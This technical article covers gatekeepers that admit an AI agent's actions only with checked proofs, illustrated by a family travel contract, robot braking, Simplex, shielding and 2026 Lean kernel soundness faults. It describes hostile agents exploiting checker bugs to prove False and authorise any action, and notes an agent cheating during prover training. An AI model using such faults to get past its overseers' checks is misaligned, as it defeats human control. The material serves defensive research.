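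An agent can also ask for a fresh permission to do the same thing, perhaps because it never received confirmation of the first attempt. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) notes that tracking used permissions doesn't stop this. In the travel contract, the second request needs its own proof, and the ledger already includes the first payment, so the second can't exceed the budget. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system with a core verified in Lean, similarly counts every admitted attempt against a quota, even when the outcome is unknown. But the travel agent could still book the same room twice if the family has enough money left and the constraint doesn't forbid duplicates.

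*AgentBouncer* is designed to reuse its decisions for the rest of a run. This is reasonable for permission to read a folder, but not for permission to make a payment, because each payment leaves the agent with less to spend.

### Keeping a proof valid while the world changes

The world can change between the agent's looking at it and acting on it, even if the request stays the same. Programmers call the resulting errors *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaws. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied them in agents that use language models and proposed several remedies, such as merging the tool that checks a fact with the tool that relies on it. Together, the remedies reduced the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks, according to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The time between looking and acting can be very short. *Atomicity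 for Agents* (2026) examines web pages that change after a browser agent has chosen where to click, so that the same click does something else.

Ciliberto and colleagues deal with such changes through the allowance of control steps in each request. For an allowance of n steps, the *delayed obligation* is that

the call has at least one modelled outcome, and only compliant ones, from every state that at most n control steps can reach from a compliant state matching the view.

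With n = 0, this is the ordinary obligation.

Suppose the booking tool pays whatever the room costs when the call starts, and the price can rise by up to 2 EUR during each control step. A proof that allows for six steps then needs a margin of 12 EUR. If the agent has committed 900 EUR and the view shows a price p, the obligation is

900 + p + 12 ≤ 2,000,

and the highest price that passes is 1,088 EUR. For a room at 1,090 EUR, the agent can still prove the obligation for five steps, since the total is then at most exactly 2,000 EUR. But if the proof isn't ready and checked by then, the request expires and the agent has to start again from a newer view.

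The six steps begin with the view, so they include the time the agent spends writing the proof. They don't include the call, so if the price can rise during the call, the tool model has to cover that separately. The allowance is measured in steps rather than seconds, so if the price rises by the minute, the designers also need to limit how long a control step can take.

There are also short gaps between operations, normally of microseconds. Ciliberto and colleagues treat a longer gap as part of the operation before it, which makes the models slightly more cautious. If the gatekeeper's computer could pause for an unlimited time, the designers would need a safeguard that still works during the pause, such as a permission that expires unless the gatekeeper renews it.

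### Fallback control

Conditions can change between the agent's requests, so the gatekeeper has to maintain the constraint in the meantime. In each control step, it reads the state and then waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. For the travel contract, it waits unless the consulate refuses the visa or the deadline is near, in which case it ends the contract and returns the 300 EUR to the family.

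In another example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a company lets an agent run computing jobs in the cloud within a budget. Suppose the budget is 100 EUR, the jobs cost up to 2 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes up to three minutes. The obvious constraint, that the bill must not exceed 100 EUR, is too weak. At 99 EUR it still holds, but the bill could reach 105 EUR before the jobs stop. The constraint must therefore keep enough money in reserve for the shutdown:

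bill + 2 × 3 ≤ 100,

so the bill may not exceed 94 EUR while the jobs are running normally. If each control step that waits lasts five minutes, control can afford to wait only while the bill is at most 84 EUR. Above that, it has to stop the jobs. In the worst case, the bill rises from 84 to 94 EUR during the wait and reaches 100 EUR as the last job stops.

The agent can't spend the reserve, because its own calls must preserve the same constraint. To start jobs that double the hourly cost, it has to prove that 12 EUR will remain for the shutdown.

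The designers prove once, before the contract starts, that control preserves the constraint. Control steps therefore don't need new proofs while the system runs.

### Why the constraint holds at every instant

The main theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues is that the state satisfies the constraint at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. It has four assumptions:

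1. The checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
2. The models of the tools and of control include every state that can occur while an operation runs, including those caused by outside changes.
3. Control starts the contract only in a compliant state. From any compliant state, it passes only through compliant states.
4. The gatekeeper runs the loop as written, and each operation starts in the state where the last one ended.

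Isolation makes the second assumption realistic for every agent, since the models then don't have to include anything the agent might do directly.

The proof is by induction on the operations. The contract is inactive when the parties sign it, because nobody has yet checked that the state is compliant. By assumption 3, the first control step can activate it only in a compliant state.

Suppose every state so far has been compliant and a new operation begins. If the operation is a control step, all its modelled states are compliant by assumption 3, and the real states are among them by assumption 2.

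If the action is one of the agent's calls, the checker has accepted a proof about an earlier view. The state behind that view was compliant, and since then only control steps have happened, no more than the request allowed. The delayed obligation therefore covers the current state. The obligation is true by assumption 1, so every modelled state of the call is compliant, and by assumption 2 every real state is too.

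Either way, the next operation starts in a compliant state, so the same argument applies to it. The argument also holds for a call that never returns, because the model includes the states during a call as well as its result.

This argument doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or abilities, so a hostile agent gains nothing by sending clever requests or thousands of bad proofs. However, the theorem covers only the recorded state. It doesn't establish that the records match the real bank account or that the constraint describes what the family cares about.

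### Dead ends

The third assumption can fail even when the constraint looks sensible. Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall. At the start of each step it can keep its speed or reduce it by 1, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its speed. Its speed is 3 and there are four free cells ahead.

If the robot keeps its speed, it moves three cells and doesn't hit anything. But only one free cell is left, and from speed 3 the robot can slow only to 2 in the next step, so it hits the wall. If the constraint is "no collision", the first step meets its obligation even though it makes a crash inevitable.

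To exclude dead ends, designers need the set of states from which safety can be maintained. Call it K. It is the largest set in which

- every state satisfies the original constraint, and
- from every state, at least one available action keeps all modelled outcomes inside K.

For a bounded system, a program can find K by starting with all the states that satisfy the constraint and repeatedly removing those from which every action might lead outside the remaining set. It stops when no such states remain. Mathematicians call the result the *viability kernel*, and *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) computes it this way.

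For the robot with a top speed of 3, the first round removes speed 3 with zero or one free cell and speed 2 with no free cells, because even braking leads straight to a collision. The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells, since braking then leaves the robot at speed 2 with none. A third round removes nothing. In general, the robot can avoid the wall exactly when

free cells ≥ v(v − 1)/2,

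where v is its speed. It needs three free cells at speed 3, one at speed 2 and none at speed 1.

If the designers use this condition as the constraint, the gatekeeper refuses to let the robot stay at speed 3, because that would leave only one free cell, which isn't enough at that speed. It allows the robot to slow to 2, which leaves two free cells when the robot needs only one. The gatekeeper only has to check one action at a time because the condition already accounts for what could happen later.

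Designers using Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme would find this problem before the agent starts. If "no collision" were the only constraint, they couldn't prove assumption 3, because no control routine could keep a robot at speed 3 with one free cell from colliding. They could then choose as the constraint K or any smaller set that a control routine can keep the robot within. A smaller set may be easier to describe, but it rules out more safe actions. The shutdown reserve for the cloud jobs is a constraint of this kind.

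The travel contract has few such problems because waiting doesn't spend money or disclose a passport. In more complicated settings, K may be very hard to find. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines such a set for AI agents using a function that measures how close an agent would come to failure if it did everything possible to avoid it. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

### The Simplex architecture

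Control engineers used simple controllers to supervise complicated ones long before language models could use tools. Crenshaw (2008) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, as a way to get the safety of one algorithm and the features of another. An advanced controller normally runs the machine. A decision module hands control to a simpler, verified backup if the machine gets close to a state from which the backup might not be able to keep it safe.

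*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states that the backup can handle *recoverable*. From any of them, the backup keeps the system within that set forever. The set may be smaller than K, because it depends on one particular backup and a better one might handle more states. The decision module commonly leaves a margin equal to the furthest the system can move in one time step. The robot moves at most three cells per step, so at speed 3 the backup would start braking whenever fewer than six cells were free.

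The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the advanced controller's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one group of engineers verifies the backup and the switching logic thoroughly before deployment. Another group doesn't trust the backup and checks its planned trajectory while the system runs, so that the latest safe trajectory is always available.

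*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The architecture resembles proof-carrying actions because an untrusted component supplies something that a trusted component checks.

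More recent work has made the switching less restrictive. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues use several backup controllers for a mobile robot and work out which states each can recover from in the current conditions. The system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults, and also when the advanced controller was a model trained to imitate examples. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents. A rules engine chooses between the agents and a trusted level of validated programs, such as solvers.

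For an agent that handles email and payments, the simplest fallback is often to do nothing. But doing nothing can't undo a disclosure, and it is unsafe when a bill keeps growing. The designers still have to work out what happens after each possible interruption.

### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduces a way to compute the safe actions in advance. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, which is a problem if some errors are dangerous. The *shield* either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

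A program builds the shield by modeling a game between the system and its environment. The environment makes the worst moves that a simplified model allows, and the system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. The states from which the system can always win serve as K, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in those states.

One example is a hot-water tank that must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't allow the valve to open above 93 litres. From 93, the level can rise by at most 6 litres, to 99, before the valve may close again, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres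 before a closed valve may open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that it forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. If the real environment behaves in a way the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies.

They tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game *Seaquest*. Each shield for the first three took at most about two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests, but in *Seaquest* the shield didn't change the agent's performance. These problems were small and had known rules, though. The water tank model and its safety rules together had only 602 states.

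Later researchers extended shields to harder settings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents saw only part of the state, and only the shielded agents always met the safety requirement. Some agents trained with a shield that the researchers gradually switched off, and they performed about as well as agents that kept it. A shield can therefore help with training even if it is later removed, but the safety guarantee holds only while it is on. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the formal model automatically for a family of simulated grid worlds and computes the shield once before training. In one test, the shield guarded against an opponent's worst possible behaviour, so the agent could concentrate on its task.

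A shield decides by itself which actions are safe, so it needs a model simple enough for a program to analyse completely. Once the shield has been built, each decision is quick and the agent doesn't have to prove anything. A proof-carrying gatekeeper can handle constraints and state spaces for which no such analysis exists. When it refuses an action, it continues with its control steps while the agent tries again, rather than substituting a better action.

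### Safety and progress

A gatekeeper can stop bad actions, but it can't guarantee that a task gets done. Computer scientists call a requirement a *safety property* if every violation happens at a definite point, such as when spending passes 2,000 EUR. A gatekeeper can enforce a safety property by refusing the action that would break it. "The visa will eventually be granted" is a *liveness property*. However long the family has waited, the consulate might still grant the visa tomorrow, so the gatekeeper has no particular action to refuse.

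The agent may also stop sending requests, fail to find proofs or spend the money on rooms that don't make a complete trip. In each case, the constraint still holds but the family has no holiday. Similarly, a robot that stops in front of a wall is safe, even if its job was to deliver something on the other side.

A deadline turns part of the problem into a safety problem. Ciliberto and colleagues add the condition that an active contract's clock must not pass day 30. The control steps must then start closing the contract early enough to meet the deadline, even if the agent does nothing. The condition also prevents the agent from blocking the loop past the deadline with a call. If the tool model allows a call to run that long, the call's obligation is false, so a tool that can be slow needs a time limit.

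The contract has three possible outcomes. It never starts because the initial conditions don't hold, it pays the agency after a proof that the trip is complete, or control terminates it and refunds the family. The family can't veto a payment once the agent has proved that the goal holds. But the gatekeeper can only start the transfer; the payment provider has to complete it.

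## The small trusted checker

The theorem that the constraint always holds assumes that the checker accepts only proofs of true statements. One exception can ruin the guarantee, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If an agent gets the checker to accept a proof of "False", the logical symbol for a statement that never holds, the agent can then prove any obligation, including the one for sending the passport to a stranger.

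Designers therefore try to keep the checker small. People can read a small program line by line, prove it correct, or rewrite it from scratch and compare the two versions. They can't do this with the proposer, and often can't read the proofs either. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of that theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean. Confidence in a proof that long depends on the programs that checked it.

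### How proof assistants separate checking from search

In the 1970s, Robin Milner and his colleagues in Edinburgh built a proof assistant called LCF. Its programming language has a data type for theorems, and only a few basic functions can create data of that type. Each applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write proof-search programs of any complexity, but these programs can obtain a theorem only by calling the basic functions, so a bug in the search can't produce a false theorem. The basic functions form the *kernel*. HOL Light, a later system of this kind, has a kernel of about 400 lines.

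Paulson (2012) recalls in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* that LCF also didn't need to store whole proofs, which tended to fill the computer's memory. Not storing the proof suits a gatekeeper less well, because the agent finds its proof elsewhere and must send something the gatekeeper can check. Lean uses another approach, associated with the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The user writes a short script, Lean's front end expands it into a fully explicit proof, and the kernel checks the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that people can then verify the finished proof without trusting the software that helped write it.

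Kernels differ greatly in size. Lean's kernel has to infer types, simplify expressions, and decide when two expressions are equal by definition. It also processes users' definitions of new data types and has optional shortcuts for numbers and text. In a mailing-list debate about formal verification, Wiedijk (2014) wrote that only the HOL family really has small kernels, and that Coq's is "a large piece of code". Coq, now called Rocq, has occasionally had soundness faults because many features interact in its kernel.

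### A minimal checker for proof-carrying code

In Necula and Lee's scheme, the host also has to trust the procedure that turns a program into a formula. In a later commercial version for Java, that procedure took 23,000 lines of C. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, removed it from the trusted computing base. They described the processor's instructions in logic and defined safety directly in those terms, which left everything else for the code's author to prove. What remained came to fewer than 2,700 lines:

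| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Reading the proof file | 428 |
| Checking the steps and comparing expressions | 167 |
| Rest of the checker | 208 |
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the processor | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |

The code that does the logical checking is only 167 lines long. The parser is more than twice as long, and the description of the processor makes up over half the total. A gatekeeper for agents will probably have similar proportions, with models of the tools in place of the processor description. Those models are also harder to get right, because tools such as booking sites are not documented as exactly as processors are.

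### What else has to be right

Suppose a developer advertises a gatekeeper as 31 lines of Python. Anyone who knows Python can read those lines in a few minutes, and in a small model a program may even be able to test every case. But the trusted computing base contains much more:

- The definitions determine which actions count as safe. If the developer forgot the booking fee, 31 correct lines will enforce the wrong limit.
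- The axioms are whatever the gatekeeper assumes without proof, such as the account balance that a bank's website reports.
- The parser turns the agent's message into data. By default, Python's standard JSON parser accepts the value NaN, which stands for "not a number". NaN is never greater than anything, so a rule that refuses a payment when the amount is greater than the money left would admit a payment of NaN.
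- The interpreter that compiles and runs the 31 lines consists of hundreds of thousands of lines of C. Other Python code in the same process can also replace the gatekeeper's functions while it runs.
- The operating system has to keep the agent out of the gatekeeper's memory and files, and the hardware has to execute instructions correctly.

The 31 lines are still worth having, because a designer is most likely to make mistakes in the decision rule. But the count covers only that rule, which is just part of what people have to trust.

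In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan tested how much a verified program's surroundings matter. Ten AI agents had written a compression program in Lean and proved that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to find bugs. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the program itself.

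It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the program's archive reader, which nobody had verified. The reader used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A request for an extremely large block of memory could return a tiny one, and the program would then write past its end. The verified part held up well, but its proof assumed that the runtime worked.

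Trail of Bits found a fault in a similar place while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Lean can speed up a proof by compiling a calculation and trusting its result. For one text operation with an extremely large input, the compiled code gave a different answer from the operation's logical definition. The two answers contradicted each other, and Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, and the list for this proof included an extra one for the compiled calculation. A gatekeeper that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

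### The faults in Lean's kernel in 2026

Nobody reported a soundness fault in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4's kernel does more, and in 2026 people began using AI to search it for such faults.

Patrick Hulin found the first fault of the summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault could make the kernel accept a proof of False. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, fixed it on 22 July. A Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, which is how users add their own notation and proof tactics. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the fault was less serious than it sounds because the attack needed a hostile program of this kind in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. People who used comparator, a tool that keeps these programs away from the final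 check, were not at risk.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of another fault in its kernel. On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warned that this attack worked even through comparator.

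Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes the cause in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Some data types refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these types into a simpler form. If the definition never used some part of the original, the translation dropped that part before the kernel checked it. Lean's front end does check that part, so nobody writing ordinary Lean would have noticed. An attacker could bypass the front end and send the kernel a definition with something invalid in the unchecked part. De Moura stresses that this was a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic.

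The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey. Nanoda checked the place that Lean's kernel did not, but the copy that Kumar's proof passed was a week old and had an unrelated fault, which Jeremy Chen had already reported and Bailey's project had fixed. In the place that the kernel did not check, the proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The current version of nanoda would have rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its code for these data types is a port of the official code.

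Kumar thinks the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both discoveries came in the same month because AI models had become good enough to make them.

The security firm VulnCheck rated the severity of the kernel fault 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*. That rating may be reasonable for a mathematician who checks only colleagues' proofs, but few faults would be more serious for a gatekeeper that relies on this kernel alone.

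The developers then went through the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to it, including fixes for another fault that worked through comparator. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* fixes three more faults, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. By a count of the release notes, the developers fixed eight soundness faults in the kernel and closely connected code between 22 July and 21 August.

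| Fault | Fixed in | What would have caught a bad proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile program in the kernel's process | 4.32.1 | Comparator |
| Unchecked part of a data type | 4.32.2 | Current nanoda, but not lean4lean |
| Error in classifying some types as statements | 4.33.0 | An external checker such as nanoda |
| Stored comparisons made answers depend on the order of questions | 4.33.1 | Nanoda |
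| Expression wrongly treated as data instead of a proof | 4.33.1 | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | 4.33.1 | Any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

At least one checker would probably have caught each of these faults, but neither nanoda nor lean4lean would have caught them all. The fourth fault came from a feature meant to make the kernel faster. The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and combined them in a way that its comparison procedure didn't justify. Lean also uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on large numbers, and the August release required a newer version of GMP because older ones had bugs that could lead to wrong results. Fast kernels need code like this, which makes them somewhat harder to trust.

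### Honest and hostile provers

Users of proof assistants used to worry little about such faults. In an older mailing-list exchange with Schmalz, Kumar and others, Lawrence Paulson, creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he had seen many pieces of work spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties, but never one spoiled by a soundness bug.

This is convincing for honest users, because someone who wants to prove a true theorem has no reason to construct a strange data type that the front end would reject. According to the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, each of the three faults OpenAI reported needs a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only when proofs come from an untrusted source. Every proof submitted to a gate comes from an untrusted source. A capable agent may need only an afternoon to find a fault that honest users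 would almost never meet, and it can keep using the fault until someone notices.

An agent can cheat without being malicious, as happened during LongCat-Flash-Prover's training. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean FRO's manual, classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them.

Expectations about AI's hacking ability have changed quickly. In a late December discussion of comparator, Rute (2025) wrote that its strictest rules guard against very sophisticated hacking that he considered beyond the AI of the time. Seven months later, people were using AI to break the kernel itself. This doesn't directly contradict Rute, because he was talking about attacks on the checking environment rather than the kernel.

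### Several independent checkers

One remedy is to run several checkers and admit an action only if all of them accept the proof. The Lean FRO (2026) argues that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. If two checkers each accepted one in a thousand bad proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same bad proof only one time in a million.

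An attacker can do much better than those odds by searching for a bad proof that passes both checkers, as the Collatz disproof did. Checkers can also share mistakes. One of Lean4lean's came from copied code, while nanoda, a separate implementation, accepted the same bad proof as the official kernel in one of the cases that OpenAI reported. A second checker still helps a great deal because the attacker needs two faults that work together, but users need the current version of both checkers.

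The number of alternative Lean checkers has grown quickly. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) announced that the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, had five entries, three of them serious and complete. By late November, the Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* listed 36, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The Arena tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no required answer.

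Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The other 27 accepted none, and eleven of them classified every valid and invalid proof correctly. The fastest entry, nano-lean, checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about one minute of computing time, compared with 16 minutes for nanoda and 34 for the official kernel.

These results are encouraging, but the 36 entries aren't all independent. Some are versions of the same program, and others may have borrowed code or ideas. The tests also contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of. The official kernel now passes all 97, yet it had several unknown faults in July. The Arena is good at eliminating weak checkers and stopping old faults from returning, but it doesn't show that a checker is sound.

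Requiring every checker to accept also reduces completeness. If one of them can't handle a valid proof, the gatekeeper refuses a safe action. A travel agent then usually has to find a different proof. Where refusals are dangerous, the designers need a good fallback control.

### Simpler logics

Paulson responded to the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and could find a monstrous new one tomorrow. The question in his title is a good one, because much of what Lean's kernel does can happen outside it.

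In the HOL family, the kernel has no built-in support for trees or lists. When a user defines a tree, code outside the kernel builds it from simpler objects and proves its expected properties. If that code contains a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error message. Lean 3 handled the kind of type behind the Collatz disproof in a similar way. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel, where a mistake can lead to a false theorem.

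Many mathematicians value Lean's logic for being more expressive than HOL's, and moving work out of the kernel can make proofs longer and slower to check. Breitner's lean-inductive-models is a compromise that translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both attacks that an OpenAI agent built from the fault with stored comparisons.

A gatekeeper may not need all of Lean's logic. The travel contract's obligations are mostly routine, so a designer could require their proofs in a much smaller language and use Lean only for obligations that need it, such as those about programs the agent writes.

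### Verified checkers

Another remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Candle*, by Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, describes a version of HOL Light with a correctness proof that covers the machine code the computer runs. The proof shows that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. A bug like the one in the Collatz affair would have made this impossible to prove.

According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the theorem covers only what the program outputs on one special channel that the kernel controls. A gatekeeper would therefore have to read its answers from that channel. Candle needs Linux and a C compiler, so the operating system, the compiled supporting code and the hardware remain in the trusted computing base.

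Verifying a checker for Lean is harder. A proof on paper shows that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets is consistent. Some assumption of this kind will always remain, because Gödel showed that a consistent logic this strong can't prove its own consistency. But the January 2026 conference talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* reported that nobody had formalised the proof of soundness and that people didn't yet completely understand the theory behind the language.

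Lean now ships with two kernels that its manual describes as verified, con-leche and con-ron, and with lean4lean, which is partially verified. In the Arena, neither con-leche nor con-ron accepted an invalid proof. They gave no verdict on three invalid proofs and six valid ones, which is a sensible trade for a gatekeeper because it can reject any proof without a verdict. Con-ron also checked Mathlib in less than a third of the official kernel's time, so a verified checker need not be slow.

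### Checking in isolation

Comparator, which the Lean FRO originally developed for AI mathematics competitions, deals with attacks that never touch the logic. A trusted person writes a *challenge*, a file that states the theorem without a proof. The untrusted party submits a *solution* with the same theorem and a proof. According to the Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the tool then

1. builds the solution in a sandbox, where any hostile program in it can do little damage,
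2. exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data,
3. confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the challenge,
4. confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and
5. has a fresh copy of the kernel check the exported proof.

The agent's programs can run only in the first step, so they can't interfere with the final check. Comparator also catches tricks with notation. Its strictest mode, which the manual recommends for malicious proofs, runs several independently written kernels. According to the Lean FRO's history of the language, Anthropic published results about the Riemann zeta function in August 2026 with Lean proofs that pass comparator.

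In a gatekeeper, the obligation would replace the challenge. The designers could also drop the first step by having the agent build its own proof and send only the exported data. The gatekeeper would then never run anything the agent wrote, and it wouldn't depend on a sandbox for building proofs. That seems worth doing, because comparator's sandbox has already needed a workaround for a weakness that a future version of Linux will fix.

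Exported data can still make a checker use too much time or memory. A short proof could make Lean's kernel compute a number that took up many gigabytes, until the August release set a limit of 128 megabytes. A gatekeeper should limit both time and memory and refuse any proof that exceeds either limit. It should also check the contract's library of definitions and lemmas once, in advance. Otherwise, if the contract used all of Mathlib, approving a single action such as a hotel booking could take half an hour.

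Comparator can't check whether a challenge expresses what people want, and the danger is greatest when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the hypothesis. The solver can supply the hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The Lean FRO recommends that a person or another program always review such answers. A gatekeeper can avoid this problem by leaving no definitions to fill in within its obligations.

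The speed of the summer's repairs also creates a problem for contracts that run for weeks. If someone discovers a fault in the checker on day ten, the gatekeeper that the family and the travel agency agreed on is unsafe, but neither party should be able to replace it alone. They need to agree in advance who may install a repaired checker and whether the gatekeeper should stop admitting the agent's actions until then.

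## Checking every case or testing a sample

A sound proof checker is only one part of a gatekeeper. Other code has to read the state, build the obligation and run the right call, and a mistake in any of these could let an unsafe action through. Some gatekeepers check no proofs and instead compute whether an action is safe. In either case, the designers need to find out whether the program admits the right actions. They can try every case if the modelled system is small. Otherwise, they have to test a sample or find an argument that covers all the cases at once.

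### A warehouse with 1,176 transitions

Tesseract Academy's *The gate you can trust* describes a consultancy's own small demonstration of the first approach. Two robots move around a warehouse of nine cells, arranged three by three, and draw on a shared battery budget. One cell is a hazard that does irreversible damage. Three invariants must hold in every state:

- the robots are not in the same cell,
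- neither robot is in the hazard cell, and
- the battery charge is not negative.

The proposer suggests a joint move for the two robots and attaches a certificate containing the predicted next state and a claim that this state is safe. The gatekeeper computes the next state itself and refuses the move if its result doesn't match the one in the certificate. It then tests the next state against the three invariants.

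To test the gatekeeper, a program listed all 96 states the robots can reach and tried every joint move from each one, for a total of 1,176 *transitions*. The gatekeeper blocked all 672 transitions that lead to an unsafe state and admitted the other 504, so it is both sound and complete within this model. At the reported 0.36 microseconds per check, all 1,176 checks take less than half a millisecond.

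Tesseract Academy also ran the gatekeeper on Commons Harvest, a game about sharing a resource, and on Island Navigation, one of DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds. In Island Navigation, an agent has to get to a goal without stepping into the water. It can reach 21 cells and has four possible moves from each, for a total of 84. The gatekeeper blocked all 10 moves that lead into the water and admitted the other 74. This test is even smaller than the warehouse test, but DeepMind drew the map and defined what counts as safe, so Tesseract Academy couldn't choose rules that suited its program.

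### What the warehouse result leaves open

The certificate in this design adds no safety. The gatekeeper calculates the next state without it, so a version that ignored certificates would block the same 672 unsafe moves. The certificate can only cause extra refusals, when the proposer predicts the wrong outcome for a safe move. Tesseract Academy reports as a separate result that the gatekeeper blocked all 672 when the proposer falsely claimed they were safe. This follows from the first result, because the gatekeeper doesn't use that claim.

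Finding a safe move isn't hard here either, because each state has about twelve joint moves and the gatekeeper could try them all. In practice, the setup works like a set of rules that the gatekeeper can check on its own. A certificate would matter if the gatekeeper couldn't compute the answer itself, for example because the move started a program that might run for hours.

A more serious problem arises if the gatekeeper and the program that tests it use the same *transition function*, the code that calculates the next state from the current state and a move. The test then can't detect a mistake in that function. For example, a loaded robot might use two units of charge per move while the function subtracts only one. With one unit left, the gatekeeper calculates that zero will remain and admits the move. The test also calculates zero and counts the decision as correct. The gatekeeper would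 still score 1,176 out of 1,176, but a real robot would run out of charge halfway between two shelves.

The invariants can also be incomplete. If the robots are in neighbouring cells and swap places, they are in different cells before and after the move, so the move satisfies all three invariants, but real robots would collide on the way. Unless the transition function rules out swaps, an exhaustive test counts this move as safe.

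Tesseract Academy used the same 31-line trusted core in all three environments. The code that describes each environment's moves and dangers must therefore be outside the core, and people have to trust that code too. The consultancy points out that it hasn't supplied a machine-checked proof of the checker and that large systems would need other methods.

Exhaustive testing would still catch a reversed comparison or a forgotten corner of the grid, provided that the test has its own definition of a safe move. A second transition function would make the test much stronger, especially if someone else wrote it from the robots' documentation. Since the program has a list of every state, it could also look for dead ends, such as a state in which the battery is empty and every move needs charge.

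### What a random sample can show

Suppose the gatekeeper makes the wrong decision on exactly one of the 1,176 transitions. A tester who doesn't want to try them all picks transitions at random, each time from the full list. The chance that n tests all miss the fault is

(1 − 1/1,176)^n.

| Random tests | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,176 | 37% |
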